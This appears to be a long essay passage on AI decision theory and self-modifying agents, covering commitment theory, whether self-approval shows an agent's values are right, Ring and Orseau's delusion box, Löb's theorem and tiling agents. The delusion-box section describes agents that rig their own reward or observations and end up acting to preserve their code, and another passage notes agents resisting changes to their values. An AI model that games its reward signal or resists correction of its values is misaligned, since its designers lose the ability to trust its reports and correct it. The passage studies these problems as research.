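| Reason for paying | Does it apply if the agent never had a chance to commit? | Does it apply if the coin is a digit of pi that the agent now knows? |
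| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent committed itself in advance | No | Yes, if it committed before it knew the digit |
| It cares what happens in a world where the coin landed the other way | Yes, if it thinks such a world may exist | Hardly, since that world is impossible |
| It may be a simulation that the Predictor is running | Yes | Unclear |
| It has rejected the rival theories and adopted UDT | Yes | Only if it has grounds for giving weight to the impossible |

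An agent that pays because of an earlier commitment need not claim that paying is rational now. If it cares about the other world, or suspects that it is a simulation, it has a reason to pay by its present values and beliefs, and needs neither premise of the argument from self-abandonment. Someone in the online discussion of Schwarz's case suggested the reason based on simulation, arguing that the victim can't assume she is the real one. But this reason can easily fail. For instance, the Predictor might simulate a paperclip maximiser as an agent that wants staplers, and the simulated agent would then gain nothing it wanted by paying. Only someone who adopts UDT directly claims that paying is rational even if it makes things worse by her present values and beliefs.

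In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, Schmied proposes keeping the commitment but dropping that claim. He invites readers to make a "great commitment" to do, from now on, whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Decision theory would study which choices are rational, and commitment theory would study how people should make their future selves choose irrationally. He believes the resulting advice is the same as FDT's.

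Schmied tests this on a case adapted from the philosopher William MacAskill. The last person in the universe must take one of two transparent boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn her to death, and the right one will cover her living room in glitter. A predictor that errs once in a trillion trillion times put the bomb there because it expected her to take the right box. It would have left the left box empty if it had expected her to take that one. If she had committed to the left box before the prediction, she would almost certainly have avoided hours of cleaning and lost nothing, so under FDT she should take it now and burn. Many people find this absurd. Schmied describes her as being loyal to her past self despite the terrible result, which is at least a recognisable way for a person to act.

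This reading gives up the same-standard premise, since a commitment can be worth making even if the act it leads to is irrational. It keeps the binding premise only as loyalty to a commitment the agent has actually made. Schwarz and DiGiovanni could accept much of this, although DiGiovanni would ask whether the reader had bound herself or merely formed an intention. Schmied thinks it is an empirical question whether anyone could keep the commitment in front of the bomb.

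Wei Dai, who first proposed UDT, objected that Schmied gives up the word "rational" too soon. Dai would first want to rule out a more elegant theory on which an agent always does what is rational. The great commitment is an extra clause of the kind Yudkowsky hoped to avoid. Schmied agrees that the commitment is an incomplete account. He prefers an updateless version of evidential decision theory, and in *Decision theory and metaphysics* he presents commitment theory as an uncontroversial starting point.

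Schmied also argues that the date of the commitment hardly matters for people, because nobody has predicted their earlier selves closely enough to exploit the prediction. A program is more exposed, since others may have copied its original code. It can't commit to anything before it first runs, so its response to a blackmailer who read that code depends on the decision procedure its designers gave it.

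## Accurate maps and copies of a fantasy map

The CDT agents that rewrote themselves at seven o'clock and at noon ended up with different designs, but each approved of its own, so an observer who asked whether they were well designed would get the same answer from both.

If several careful surveyors map the same island independently, their maps agree because each one fits the island. If somebody invents a country, draws a map of it and prints a hundred copies, those maps also agree, and more closely than the surveyors' maps, which will differ in minor details such as streams. Checking how well copies of a map match therefore cannot show whether the map is accurate.

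Copying is enough to explain why an agent and a successor with the same values agree about what is valuable, whatever those values are, since an agent that maximises expected utility will normally pass on its goal as a means of achieving it. They may instead agree because their values fit whatever makes values right, but their agreement alone doesn't show this. Surveyors' maps of an island depend on the island itself, so if its harbour had been on the north coast, every map would have shown it there, whereas a paperclip maximiser's successor would still want paperclips if they had been worthless all along. Just as further copies of a fantasy map don't make the invented country real, agreement across a thousand generations of successors is no further evidence that their values are right.

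*The Useful Idea of Truth*, a LessWrong essay, describes a similar problem with checking one's own beliefs. According to the essay, someone who calls her own belief true is comparing her map of what she believes with her map of the world. People are usually right about what they believe, so the two maps nearly always match, even when the belief is false.

### What self-approval is evidence for

Some invented numbers make the point more exact. Suppose that one design in ten has the right values, and that an observer tests each design by finding out whether it approves of itself. Let a be the proportion of right designs that pass and b the proportion of wrong ones. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that a design that passes has the right values is

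P(right, given a pass) = 0.1a / (0.1a + 0.9b)

Here is what happens with 1,000 designs, of which 100 are right, under different assumptions about which ones fail.

| Assumption | Right designs that pass | Wrong designs that pass | Chance that a passing design is right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every design passes | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Half the wrong designs fail | 100 | 450 | 18% |
| Half of all designs fail, right or wrong | 50 | 450 | 10% |
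| Half the right designs fail | 50 | 900 | 5% |

Only the ratio of a to b matters. For a design that passes to have an even chance of being right, right designs would have to pass at nine times the rate of wrong ones.

For values, the theorems on goal preservation suggest that the top row is close to the truth. Hibbard's proof and the one by Everitt and colleagues work for any utility function, whether it counts paperclips or happy people. Some values do undermine themselves. An agent that wanted above all to become a different kind of agent would fail the test. If such values are more common among wrong designs than right ones, passing is slight evidence that a design is right, but they seem unlikely to account for half the wrong designs.

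Decision procedures are different, because many agents disapprove of theirs. A CDT agent that expects to meet Predictors fails the test whether it wants money, paperclips or an end to malaria, so these failures belong in the row where half of all designs fail. They leave fewer CDT agents among those that pass, but the proportion with the right values stays at 10%. An observer who learns that an agent approves of its whole design may therefore learn something about how it chooses, but not whether it wants the right things.

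### Mistakes that correct themselves

Yudkowsky calls a property a reflectively consistent degree of freedom when it can be set in several ways and an agent with any of those settings would want to keep the one it has. A self-improving agent will tend to correct ordinary incompetence, but not a bad setting of such a property.

An agent's goal gives it a reason to correct mistaken beliefs that hinder that goal, but not to correct the goal itself when it harms others. Suppose a paperclip maximiser believes that its machines make 1,000 paperclips an hour at high speed and 900 at low speed, when in fact they jam at high speed and make only 700. It loses 200 paperclips an hour, so it has a reason to check its belief, and it can correct the mistake by counting a day's output. If the mistake is that it wants paperclips at all, it loses nothing by its own standard. Even learning everything about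 what human beings want would give it no new reason to satisfy those wants.

Yudkowsky also explains the point in terms of what an agent can learn from its surroundings. A machine that understands general relativity will find a simple definition for a category whose boundary depends on that physics. But when the boundary depends on what people value, there may be no simple definition, however much the machine knows about the world, and somebody has to supply the missing information separately.

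The same goes for decision theories. Yudkowsky gives this as one reason why the Machine Intelligence Research Institute studies them rather than computer vision, which a sufficiently advanced system would work out for itself.

Prior probabilities, which an agent holds before it has any evidence, are an awkward case because they look like beliefs about facts. Evidence does correct many bad priors. An agent that starts out expecting a fair coin to land heads nine times in ten will usually correct its estimate after enough tosses. However, a Bayesian agent wants its successors to have its current prior, updated on whatever it has learned, so some faults may survive. Yudkowsky's example is vulnerability to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger makes a threat so enormous that even a minute chance of its being genuine dominates the calculation. Suppose the stranger demands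 $5 and threatens to kill 10³⁰ people, and the agent assigns a probability of 10⁻²⁰ to the threat being genuine. Refusing would then mean ten billion expected deaths, so the agent pays. It could build a more sceptical successor that would keep the $5, but it would judge that successor by its current prior and expect the same ten billion deaths, so it builds another agent that pays.

### The delusion box

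An agent whose goal sounds right can still end up devoted to a fantasy if the goal refers to its observations and the agent can control them. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studies this using an imaginary device called the delusion box. Everything the world sends to the agent goes through the box first. At each step the agent chooses an action in the world and a program for the box to run. The box begins by passing everything on unchanged, but the agent can make it report anything.

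They considered four agents that share the same way of choosing and differ in what they value and how they weight the future.

| Agent | What it values | What it does with the box |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement-learning | A reward signal, which arrives with its observations | Sets the reward to its maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that count as reaching a goal, the sooner the better | Produces those observations |
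| Prediction-seeking | Predicting its next observation correctly | Produces a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out possible environments | Avoids using it constantly |

For the reinforcement-learning agent, let p be its probability that it has a delusion box, and let r be the average reward, out of 1, that it expects if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth more than p. Leaving it alone is worth less than pr + (1 − p), even on the generous assumption that the agent would earn a perfect reward in a world without a box. It follows that the agent starts using the box, at the latest, once

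p > 1 / (2 − r)

An agent that expects to earn half the maximum reward by honest means will use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that it has one. If it expects to earn 90% of the maximum, it may wait until it is about 91% sure.

The goal-seeking agent needs much less convincing, because each step of delay halves the value of reaching its goal. If reaching the goal takes ten steps in the world, and the box could produce the right observations in two, a probability of 1 in 256 is enough.

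The knowledge-seeking agent is the exception. It wants to find out which of many possible worlds it is in, and a box that repeats what the agent has told it to say can't help it do that. Ring and Orseau conclude that this agent is the only one of the four with any real interest in the world. (They present all these results as "statements" with "arguments", not as theorems.)

None of the other three agents has changed its goal or made a mistake by its own standards. The reinforcement-learning agent doesn't need a false picture of the world, because it can alter the reward and leave the rest of its observations alone. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents do have to give up accurate observations. Ring and Orseau add in a footnote that a Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful, would be no protection. This is to be expected, since using the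 box is useful according to the utility function in the proof.

"Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents" then lets the world read and overwrite the agent's code, so that the agent has something to lose. It compares this agent with a survival agent, which scores 1 as long as its code is the same as it was at the start and 0 otherwise. In a simplified case, a reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box is either intact or has turned into a "simpleton" that earns nothing. While intact, it can use the box to give itself the maximum reward. Its reward is therefore 1 exactly when its code is unchanged, so the best such agent behaves just like the survival agent, even though its designers wanted it to do something else.

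The survival agent also shows that factual mistakes don't always correct themselves. Ring and Orseau describe a world in which one action makes the agent's program vanish for a step and then return. Once the agent thinks it likely enough that it lives in such a world, it never tries that action again. If the danger later goes away, the agent won't find out. An agent corrects a wrong belief only if it has some reason to test it, and it may value its own code too much to take the risk.

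Hibbard wrote the paper that contains his proof about successors largely as an answer to the delusion box. His remedy is to calculate utility from a model of the world instead of from observations, in two stages. The agent first looks for the model q that best explains its whole history h of actions and observations, which is the one with the highest value of

P(h, given q) × ρ(q)

where ρ(q) is the model's prior probability. It then works out which hidden states of the world, z, could lie behind that history according to the model, and averages their utilities:

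u(h) = Σ P(z, given h and q) × u(h, z)

Suppose an agent wants a full warehouse and sees the warehouse through a camera. It could hang a photograph of a full warehouse in front of the lens. If its utility depends on what the camera shows, the photograph is as good as the real thing. If its utility depends on a model, the agent takes into account that it hung the photograph itself, and learns nothing from it about what is behind. If it gave the warehouse a 5% chance of being full beforehand, its utility stays at 0.05, so it would do better to fill the warehouse. As Hibbard insists, this works only if the model covers the agent's actions as well as its observations.

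He arrived at the idea by thinking about his dogs. They were out of sight as he wrote, but he was confident they were in the kitchen and thought they were reasonably happy. He cares about the dogs themselves rather than the sight of them, so he would avoid any delusion that kept him from knowing how they were.

Hibbard acknowledges that he demonstrates this with only two simple examples and has no proof for a broad class of agents. Writing the utility function is also difficult because the designer has to do it before the agent has learned its model. She might describe what she cares about in words or pictures and leave the agent to match these descriptions to something in the model it eventually learns. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching. She can't write the description at all for a world she knows nothing about.

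Even where Hibbard's remedy works, it solves only part of the problem. A paperclip maximiser built on his plan would pursue real paperclips rather than photographs of them, and it would accurately estimate how well it was doing. But an accurate model of the world doesn't determine whether paperclips are worth pursuing.

### Whether values have a territory

One might object that the comparison with maps assumes there is something for values to be right about, just as surveyors have a real island to map. If there isn't, every set of values is a map of an invented country, and it makes no sense to criticise an agent for copying a fantasy.

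Normative realists, as Carlsmith describes them, believe that there is an objective normative reality, and that people who think about ethics investigate it much as scientists investigate the physical world. In the map analogy, they believe that there is a real island to map. If they are right, the paperclip maximiser is mistaken. But realism doesn't make self-approval better evidence, because the maximiser approves of itself whether or not there are normative facts. A realist therefore needs some other reason to think that reflection helps an agent discover those facts. Philosophers commonly treat moral intuitions as imperfect evidence of the true principles, and Carlsmith asks in passing why anyone would think that. We can explain why a surveyor's observations are evidence about an island by describing how light, eyes and measuring instruments work.

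Carlsmith worries more about anti-realists who still talk as if they were mapping something. Some of them hold that the moral truth is whatever they would conclude after enough reflection. He finds this a strange sort of inquiry because it could go in any direction. If it turned towards maximising bricks, for instance, and kept going that way, it would make bricks the right thing to maximise. If the correct map is just the one people would draw after long thought about what to draw, he doesn't see why they should behave like mapmakers.

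This affects how much consistency matters. Carlsmith takes three claims that many people find plausible: that it is wrong to let a nearby child drown to save an expensive suit, that it is fine to buy the suit instead of donating the money to save a distant child, and that the two cases don't differ in any morally relevant way. These can't all be true. A realist concludes that at least one is false, because moral facts can't contradict each other. An anti-realist can't argue that way. She might say that she simply cares about being consistent, and Carlsmith quotes Nate Soares, who says he is built to care about resolving the inconsistencies he finds in himself. Carlsmith is dissatisfied with this answer, partly because it makes consistency one preference among many, like a preference for collecting stamps. His best guess is that ethics is a very general way of deciding what to do and doesn't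 describe anything.

The calculation about the 1,000 designs can still work without moral realism if "right" has some other meaning. A designer may just use "right" to mean the values she was trying to give the agent, and whether she succeeded is a matter of fact. For an agent that is supposed to learn people's values, the right values are the ones those people hold.

Readers of *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*, a LessWrong post by Stuart Armstrong, argued about whether that territory exists. One wanted to replace moral philosophy with a scientific model of how people evaluate things. Another replied that such a model would have human intuition as its territory, and that a theory nobody checked against people's intuitions might be clear, consistent and completely unpersuasive. Someone denied that there was any territory here and, when asked how the thoughts and feelings that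 people would have in various situations could fail to be one, answered "By not existing." That seems too quick. It is harder to establish what a person would feel about a situation that never arises than to establish a physical location, but psychologists and novelists both seem to make some progress. A more serious difficulty is that different people would feel different things, so the agent has several territories to map and no instructions about which one to use.

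An agent may also be a poor surveyor of other people's values because it already has some of its own, just as a surveyor who owned land on the island might have an interest in where the boundaries went. Armstrong (2015) points out in *Motivated Value Selection* that a designer can't avoid this by starting with a blank slate, since an agent with no motivation wouldn't do anything, including learn. Most of the values it could start with would give it a reason to prevent any further change to them. An agent that learns its values while already acting in the world is especially well placed to act on that reason.

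Vladimir Nesov, who devised counterfactual mugging, equates reflective consistency with copying preference correctly, provided the preference also plays its proper part in the agent's decisions. He expects agents to tend towards this condition and to welcome it. Another participant in the discussion uses "gene" for any small piece of heritable information and keeps preferences separate, since people don't inherit all of them. For example, someone may prefer cats because a dog bit her as a child. Nesov finds the word "gene" misleading, because human genes persist by plain copying and don't reflect what people want.

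On Nesov's account, as the sceptic says, an agent and its successor agree because the successor is a good copy. This isn't a problem for his account, since anyone who values the original has good reason to want a faithful copy. But an outsider who doesn't know what the original was like learns from the agreement only that the copying went well.

In a separate discussion, Nesov doubted that an agent has a finished original to copy. He thought that any explicit statement of what an agent cares about is a rule of thumb, which the agent as a whole can judge and reject. When asked how an agent could design rules of thumb without an exact statement of the problem they were meant to solve, he replied that it has to use the ones it has, knowing that they may be wrong. If he is right, an agent that wrote down its preferences and copied them perfectly for ever might preserve mistakes by its own standards,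 because it would have stopped judging its preferences.

### Agreement that comes too easily

Reflective equilibrium looks like a more demanding test than self-approval, because a person usually has to give something up to reach it. The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the process for rules of inference before Rawls applied it to morality. People amend a rule if it leads to an inference they are unwilling to accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule they are unwilling to amend. Goodman held that the resulting agreement between rules and inferences is all the justification either needs. He admitted that this looks circular, but thought the circle was virtuous.

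Stich (1988), in *Reflective Equilibrium, Analytic Epistemology and the Problem of Cognitive Diversity*, objects that bad rules can pass the test of reflective equilibrium. Many people seem to reason by the gambler's fallacy, thinking that a seven at dice becomes more likely each time the dice show something else, although with fair dice the chance is one in six on every throw. Stich expects that if somebody spells out the principle and gives them time to think, they will accept both the principle and the inferences they draw from it. Some nineteenth-century logic textbooks endorse versions of it. Few people would say that the gambler's inferences are justified just because his rules and his habits match.

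Dice are a useful case because nobody disputes that there is a fact about how often they show a seven. The gambler's beliefs about them are a fantasy map of a real country. Reflection doesn't correct the map, because he reflects with the same faulty rule. A careful record of throws might, but not if he takes a run of losses as a sign that his method is due for a success.

A defender of Goodman can reply that nobody has shown that the fallacy would survive thorough reflection. Stich thinks the evidence is against her, but that it doesn't matter. If a bad rule could possibly pass the test, passing can't be what being justified *consists in*. Other defenders change the test. One version requires a person's rules to fit her views in philosophy and psychology too. Another, which Stich had proposed with the psychologist Richard Nisbett, counts only the reflective equilibrium of experts. These versions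 make clear counterexamples harder to produce, which Stich calls a "dubious virtue".

His argument doesn't rule out the weaker claim that reflective equilibrium is good *evidence* that a rule is justified. But whether it is good evidence depends on how often bad rules pass compared with good ones, as it did for the 1,000 designs.

Armstrong gives a reason to think that the comparison might support the opposite conclusion. In *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*, he considers someone who revises her morality until she no longer has any urge to change it. She stops when her morality approves of itself. She starts from her moral intuitions and hopes they will lead her somewhere good, but they aren't part of the test for stopping. He grants that some moral realists might welcome this independence from the starting point, but he objects that such processes have many possible stopping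 points. If they were tracking a single moral truth, they should reach the same one.

He also thinks that mistakes make the process stop too early. His example is a person who cares about both preserving human cultures and individual freedom, which are difficult to reconcile. If she drops one of them altogether, her task becomes easier, and the dropped value is unlikely to return because none of her remaining values gives her a reason to restore it. If, for illustration, each round of reflection carried a 1% risk of accidentally losing a particular value, and lost values never came back, that value would have a 37% chance of surviving 100 rounds and about a 5% chance of surviving 300.

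If the right values are complicated and conflict with one another, as human values seem to, an agent that has them may be among the last to stop wanting to change itself further. Agents that have discarded the difficult parts of those values will stop sooner. The bottom row of the table shows this case. Half the right designs fail and all the wrong ones pass, so passing lowers the chance that a design is right from 10% to about 5%.

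One reader wondered whether any set of values could be both good and stable under this kind of reflection, and suggested learning to live with some inconsistency. Another pointed out that the values of human societies have never settled down, and thought it might be better to ask what sort of process people want than where it should end. A third proposed a rule that resolving an inconsistency must never make an agent's morality less complex. Armstrong liked this and recalled suggesting something similar. A fourth reader saw a problem with the rule, which is that consistency and simplicity can be hard to separate. Someone who believes that morality prescribes different behaviour for people of different races could make her views both simpler and more consistent by dropping the distinction, but under the proposed rule she would have to keep it.

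## Why an agent cannot simply certify its own reasoning

The paperclip maximiser and the gambler approve of themselves so easily that their approval is weak evidence of safety. A designer might therefore require an agent to prove mathematically that its successor will be safe. Under that rule, even an agent with faultless reasoning cannot approve an exact copy of itself.

Proof is attractive because small risks accumulate over a long chain of successors. If each generation has a 0.1% chance of building an unsafe successor, the chance of getting through 1,000 generations without building one is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. A proof that covered every generation would remove that risk, as long as the reasoning behind the proof was reliable.

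### Proof, consistency and soundness

A formal theory consists of a precise language, some axioms, and rules for deriving sentences from other sentences. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule, so a simple program can check it. The standard theory of the whole numbers is Peano arithmetic (PA). Set theory (ZF, or ZFC with the axiom of choice) is much stronger, and mathematicians can formalise most of mathematics in it.

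A theory is consistent if it never proves a contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true. Every sound theory is consistent, but a consistent theory can still prove false statements.

Give every sentence and every list of sentences a code number, and a theory of numbers can express facts about proofs. "There is a proof of φ" becomes the claim that a number with a certain arithmetical property exists. Write □φ for that claim. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* lists three conditions that PA satisfies:

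1. If the theory proves φ, it also proves □φ.
2. The theory proves that if □(φ → ψ) and □φ, then □ψ.
3. The theory proves that if □φ, then □□φ.

The list doesn't include □φ → φ, the principle that if φ is provable, then φ. Every instance of this principle is true for a sound theory, so adding it to the theory's axioms looks harmless.

### Löb's theorem

The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that a theory of this kind proves □φ → φ only when it already proves φ. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* leads up to his argument with a mock proof that Santa Claus is real. The proof uses a sentence S, which says "If S is true, then Santa Claus is real." Suppose S is true. Then what it says holds, and its condition is met, so Santa Claus is real. This shows that if S is true, then Santa Claus is real. That is exactly what S says, so S is true, and therefore Santa Claus is real.

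Arithmetic can't express truth for its own sentences, which blocks the mock proof, but it can express provability. Löb's argument uses a sentence S that the theory proves equivalent to "if S is provable, then φ". The theory can then prove each of these lines:

1. S ↔ (□S → φ), by the construction of S.
2. □S → (□□S → □φ), from line 1 by conditions 1 and 2.
3. □S → □□S, by condition 3.
4. □S → □φ, from lines 2 and 3.
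5. □φ → φ, by assumption.
6. □S → φ, from lines 4 and 5.
7. S, from lines 1 and 6.
8. □S, from line 7 by condition 1.
9. φ, from lines 6 and 8.

Suppose that, for every φ, a theory proves □φ → φ, meaning that φ is true if the theory can prove it. Let φ be 0 = 1. By Löb's theorem, the theory proves 0 = 1, and from there it can prove anything.

### A parent that needs a proof

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff worked out what this means for an agent that builds successors. The agent may perform an action only if it has proved, in some theory T, that the action is safe, meaning that either nothing important happens or its goal is achieved. Building a successor is also an action, so it needs the same kind of proof.

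Imagine a version of the parcel program that works this way. It considers a successor with faster hardware, the same theory and the same rule. By reading the successor's code, it can prove that

the successor does b → □(b is safe)

for every action b. To approve the successor, it needs to prove that

the successor does b → b is safe

and the obvious way to get from one to the other is the principle □(b is safe) → b is safe. By Löb's theorem, T proves this for a particular b only if T already proves that b is safe. If the program could prove it for all actions at once, it could also prove that it was safe to throw the parcels in the river.

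The program could avoid the principle by proving in advance that each action the successor might take is safe. But a successor is worth building partly because it will find proofs that its parent hasn't found, in situations its parent hasn't considered. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore adopt what they call the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, under which a parent should reason about its successor's actions only in general terms, without working out which ones it will take. *Vingean Reflection*, by Fallenstein and Soares, treats as its own problem how an agent can reason reliably about future versions of itself that may be far more intelligent.

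Relaxing the standard of safety doesn't help much. Suppose the designer counts an action as acceptable if it is safe or if T proves that it is acceptable. This definition guarantees that whatever is provably acceptable is acceptable, which is all that Löb's theorem requires, so T proves that every action is acceptable, including unsafe ones. A chain of such proofs therefore need not end in a proof of safety, as the designer had hoped it would.

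The parent can, however, approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. Let T₀ be PA, let T₁ be T₀ plus the principle that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same principle for T₁, and so on. A parent that uses T₁ can approve a successor that uses T₀, but not one that uses T₁ or anything stronger, because it would then be vouching for its own theory. A parent that uses T₃ can therefore have descendants that use T₂, T₁ and T₀, but the chain ends there unless the last agent builds a successor that uses a theory weaker than PA.

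Starting with a stronger theory only postpones this problem. An agent could combine all the theories T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on into one and approve a successor that used any of them, but it has to pick one for the successor to use. If it picks T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀, its line has a million more generations. Logicians can extend the tower of theories further by numbering the levels with infinite ordinals, but any decreasing sequence of ordinals still ends after finitely many steps.

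The successors also become worse at mathematics. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster that grows new ones, and every strategy eventually wins. For any given height of hydra, PA can prove that the player wins, but it can't prove that the player wins against hydras of every height. T₁ can, because it adds the principle that PA's proofs are all correct. An agent that used T₁ could prove the result for all heights at once, whereas its successor would have to prove it separately for each height.

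An agent that uses this rule is not reflectively consistent, because it can't approve building an agent of its own design. Yet T may be sound, in which case a copy would be exactly as safe as the original. A CDT agent that disapproves of its design does so because it expects another design to earn more money. The parcel program has found no better design and no fault in its own, and it withholds approval only because it lacks a proof.

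### Two partial ways round

One idea is to give the agents an endless series of theories, U₀, U₁, U₂ and so on, each including the principle that whatever the next one proves is true. No theory directly includes this principle about itself. But raising every subscript in a U₀ proof by one turns it into a U₁ proof, and U₀ is strong enough to prove this. By way of U₁, U₀ can therefore prove that whatever U₀ proves is true, so it is inconsistent.

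Yudkowsky and Herreshoff repair this by having Uₙ include the principle that whatever Uₙ₊₁ proves is true *provided that the number n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF*. If ZF is consistent, no number encodes such a proof, and a program can check this for any particular n. But U₀ can't prove it for all n, so it can no longer raise the numbers in its own proofs to show that whatever it proves is true. Agents that use these theories can keep building successors forever, and each successor's theory is at least as strong as PA.

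The drawback is that U₀ proves something strange, that ZF is inconsistent. It can still prove that if no number encodes a contradiction in ZF, then U₀ is inconsistent in the old way, so it also proves that some number does encode one. Almost all mathematicians think that ZF is consistent. If they are right, U₀ is consistent but unsound, and each agent in the unending sequence can prove its successor safe by its own standards but passes on a false belief about set theory.

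Their other method, called parametric polymorphism, adds a symbol κ for a whole number that the axioms leave unspecified. A new axiom allows an agent to conclude that, if κ is greater than 0, whatever the theory proves about κ is true of κ − 1. Suppose the successor proves that some action will keep the parcels safe for κ days. Its parent can then conclude that they will be safe for κ − 1 days. The parent gets a slightly weaker assurance than its successor has, but both use the same theory, so the theory doesn't get weaker with each new successor.

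An outsider can check that the new axiom causes no contradiction. If κ is 0, the axiom has no effect. If the theory is true when κ is some number n, then everything it proves is true of n, which is what the axiom requires when κ is n + 1. So κ can be 0, therefore 1, and so on for every whole number, and the outsider can conclude that the parcels will be safe for any specified length of time. It is much less clear what κ would mean to the agent itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff offer both methods as technical demonstrations that there are ways around the obstacle, and don't suggest that a real agent should think this way.

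### What a proof of one's own consistency is worth

If an agent's theory is consistent, the agent can't use it to prove even that consistency, which is a weaker claim than soundness. Kurt Gödel showed this in 1931, in what logicians now call his second incompleteness theorem, and it also follows from Löb's theorem. A theory is consistent if it has no proof of 0 = 1. Since 0 = 1 is false, the claim that no such proof exists is equivalent to □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1. If the theory proves that sentence, then by Löb's theorem it also proves 0 = 1, so it is inconsistent.

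A theory that is strong enough for arithmetic, and whose axioms a program can recognise, proves its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. An inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency. If 10 of 1,000 such theories are inconsistent, exactly those 10 prove their own consistency. For values, self-approval was nearly useless as evidence because good and bad designs passed at much the same rate. Here only the inconsistent theories pass, so a theory that proves its own consistency should be rejected.

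Lacking a certificate is still no reason to trust a theory. Suppose we add the axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA. If PA is consistent, it can't refute this axiom, so the enlarged theory is also consistent, even though the axiom is false. Both this theory and PA are among the 990 without a certificate, so a reader who looked only for certificates couldn't tell them apart.

The certificate could come from another theory. The mathematician David Hilbert hoped to prove powerful theories consistent using a much weaker one that nobody would question. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* explains that Gödel's theorem makes this impossible, because ZFC could also prove anything that a weaker theory could prove about ZFC's consistency. A stronger theory can prove ZFC consistent, but somebody who doubts ZFC is unlikely to find the stronger theory more convincing.

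In a 1951 lecture, Gödel considered what this means for people. Someone who sees with certainty that a set of axioms is correct can also see that it is consistent, and so knows something that the axioms can't prove. If mathematicians are justified in relying on PA, their justification is something other than a proof in PA, perhaps their grasp of what whole numbers are or just the long record of people using PA without trouble. An agent could have similar grounds for relying on its own reasoning, because Gödel's and Löb's theorems limit what it can prove, not what other evidence it can gather.

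### Proving that a proof will turn up

A more recent attempt still requires proof but changes what the agent has to prove. *Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) uses a simple puzzle in which someone asks a program either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts another program as its successor. The program should take the chocolate and accept many different successors, but every program in any chain of successors must also take the chocolate.

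The natural design accepts a successor if it can prove in the theory T that the successor is *good*, meaning that every program in every chain of successors starting with it takes the chocolate. This design can't accept itself. To prove itself good, it would have to prove that any program T proves good is in fact good. That claim also covers a program that refuses the chocolate. Since that program isn't good, the claim implies that T never proves it good, which amounts to saying that T is consistent, and T can't prove this if it is consistent.

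Payor changes the definition. A program is now good if it takes the chocolate and if, whenever it accepts a successor, there is a proof that the successor is good in this same sense. The revised program accepts exactly those successors that it can prove good. When it considers a copy of itself, it has to prove that

□(Y is good) → □(Y is good)

for every program Y, which is trivial. It also accepts the original program, and every successor that the original program would have accepted.

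Payor suspects that the original version failed because it needed a single proof, of some fixed length, to guarantee all later proofs of any length. The revised program only has to show that each new successor will come with its own proof. He stresses that the idea isn't new (a LessWrong contributor called Giles proposed it 13 years earlier) and that the method is brittle. For instance, the revised program rejects a successor that looks for a proof that a proof of goodness *exists*, even though that successor would be just as safe if the theory is sound.

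The revised definition doesn't remove the need to trust the theory. To conclude that the chain will keep taking the chocolate, an observer has to infer "the next program is good" from "there is a proof that the next program is good" at every link. Payor justifies this step by assuming that T is sound. The program never has to make the inference itself, because it requires only that the proof exists.

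The soundness assumption matters. Suppose T is PA with the false axiom that PA is inconsistent. The program still accepts a copy of itself, because the formula above is trivial in any theory. Now suppose it is offered a program that takes chocolate but would accept a chocolate-refuser as its own successor. That program is good only if there is a proof that the refuser is good. No such proof exists, but T wrongly proves that everything has a proof, so the program accepts, and two generations later its successor refuses the chocolate. Payor's method lets a program accept its copies whether or not the program's reasoning is sound.

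### Trust without proof

A reader of the post asked whether probabilities would be enough for the program. If the chance of an unsafe successor shrinks quickly enough from one generation to the next, the total risk stays small however long the chain becomes. For example, risks of 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on add up to at most 2%, while a constant risk of 0.1% per generation eventually leads to an unsafe successor in almost every chain.

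Stuart Armstrong noticed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning. According to Demski, Armstrong didn't go on to show that any probabilistic agent would preserve its design. "Understanding Trust", which Demski wrote with Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport, sketches some results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility. It defines an agent at one moment as trusting an agent at another if, given the opportunity, the first doesn't prefer to modify the second. Trust is always relative to a list of possible modifications. A set of properties tiles if the agent trusts its later selves when the list includes changes that would remove those properties. This requires much less than the agent certifying its own reasoning, because it may think that its later self will make mistakes, as long as it doesn't expect to do better by interfering.

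All the results concern updateless agents and depend on a difference between two versions of UDT. UDT 1.1 chooses a whole policy, which specifies an action for every observation the agent might make. UDT 1.0, Wei Dai's original version, chooses an action only for the observation the agent has actually made, though it still evaluates that action by the agent's prior beliefs. A UDT 1.0 agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose an experimenter asks the agent twice to press a red or a green button, wipes its memory of the first press, and tells it which attempt it is on. The agent gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks it presses red on the other attempt with probability q, then red is worth $5q and green is worth $10(1 − q), so it presses red whenever q is above two-thirds. A UDT 1.0 agent that foresaw this would want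 to become a UDT 1.1 agent.

In each of the three theorems, the conclusion is that the agent doesn't strictly prefer to modify itself.

| Agent | Main assumptions | What the agent takes for granted about its later choices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UDT 1.1 | Only outward behaviour affects the outcome | Nothing, since it has already made them |
| UDT 1.0 | The same, and no problems like the one with the buttons | They are good one by one if the whole policy is |
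| UDT 1.0, reasoning about its own procedure | Each modification fixes a single later choice, and the choices don't need coordinating | They will be worth at least as much as the best choice it could fix now |

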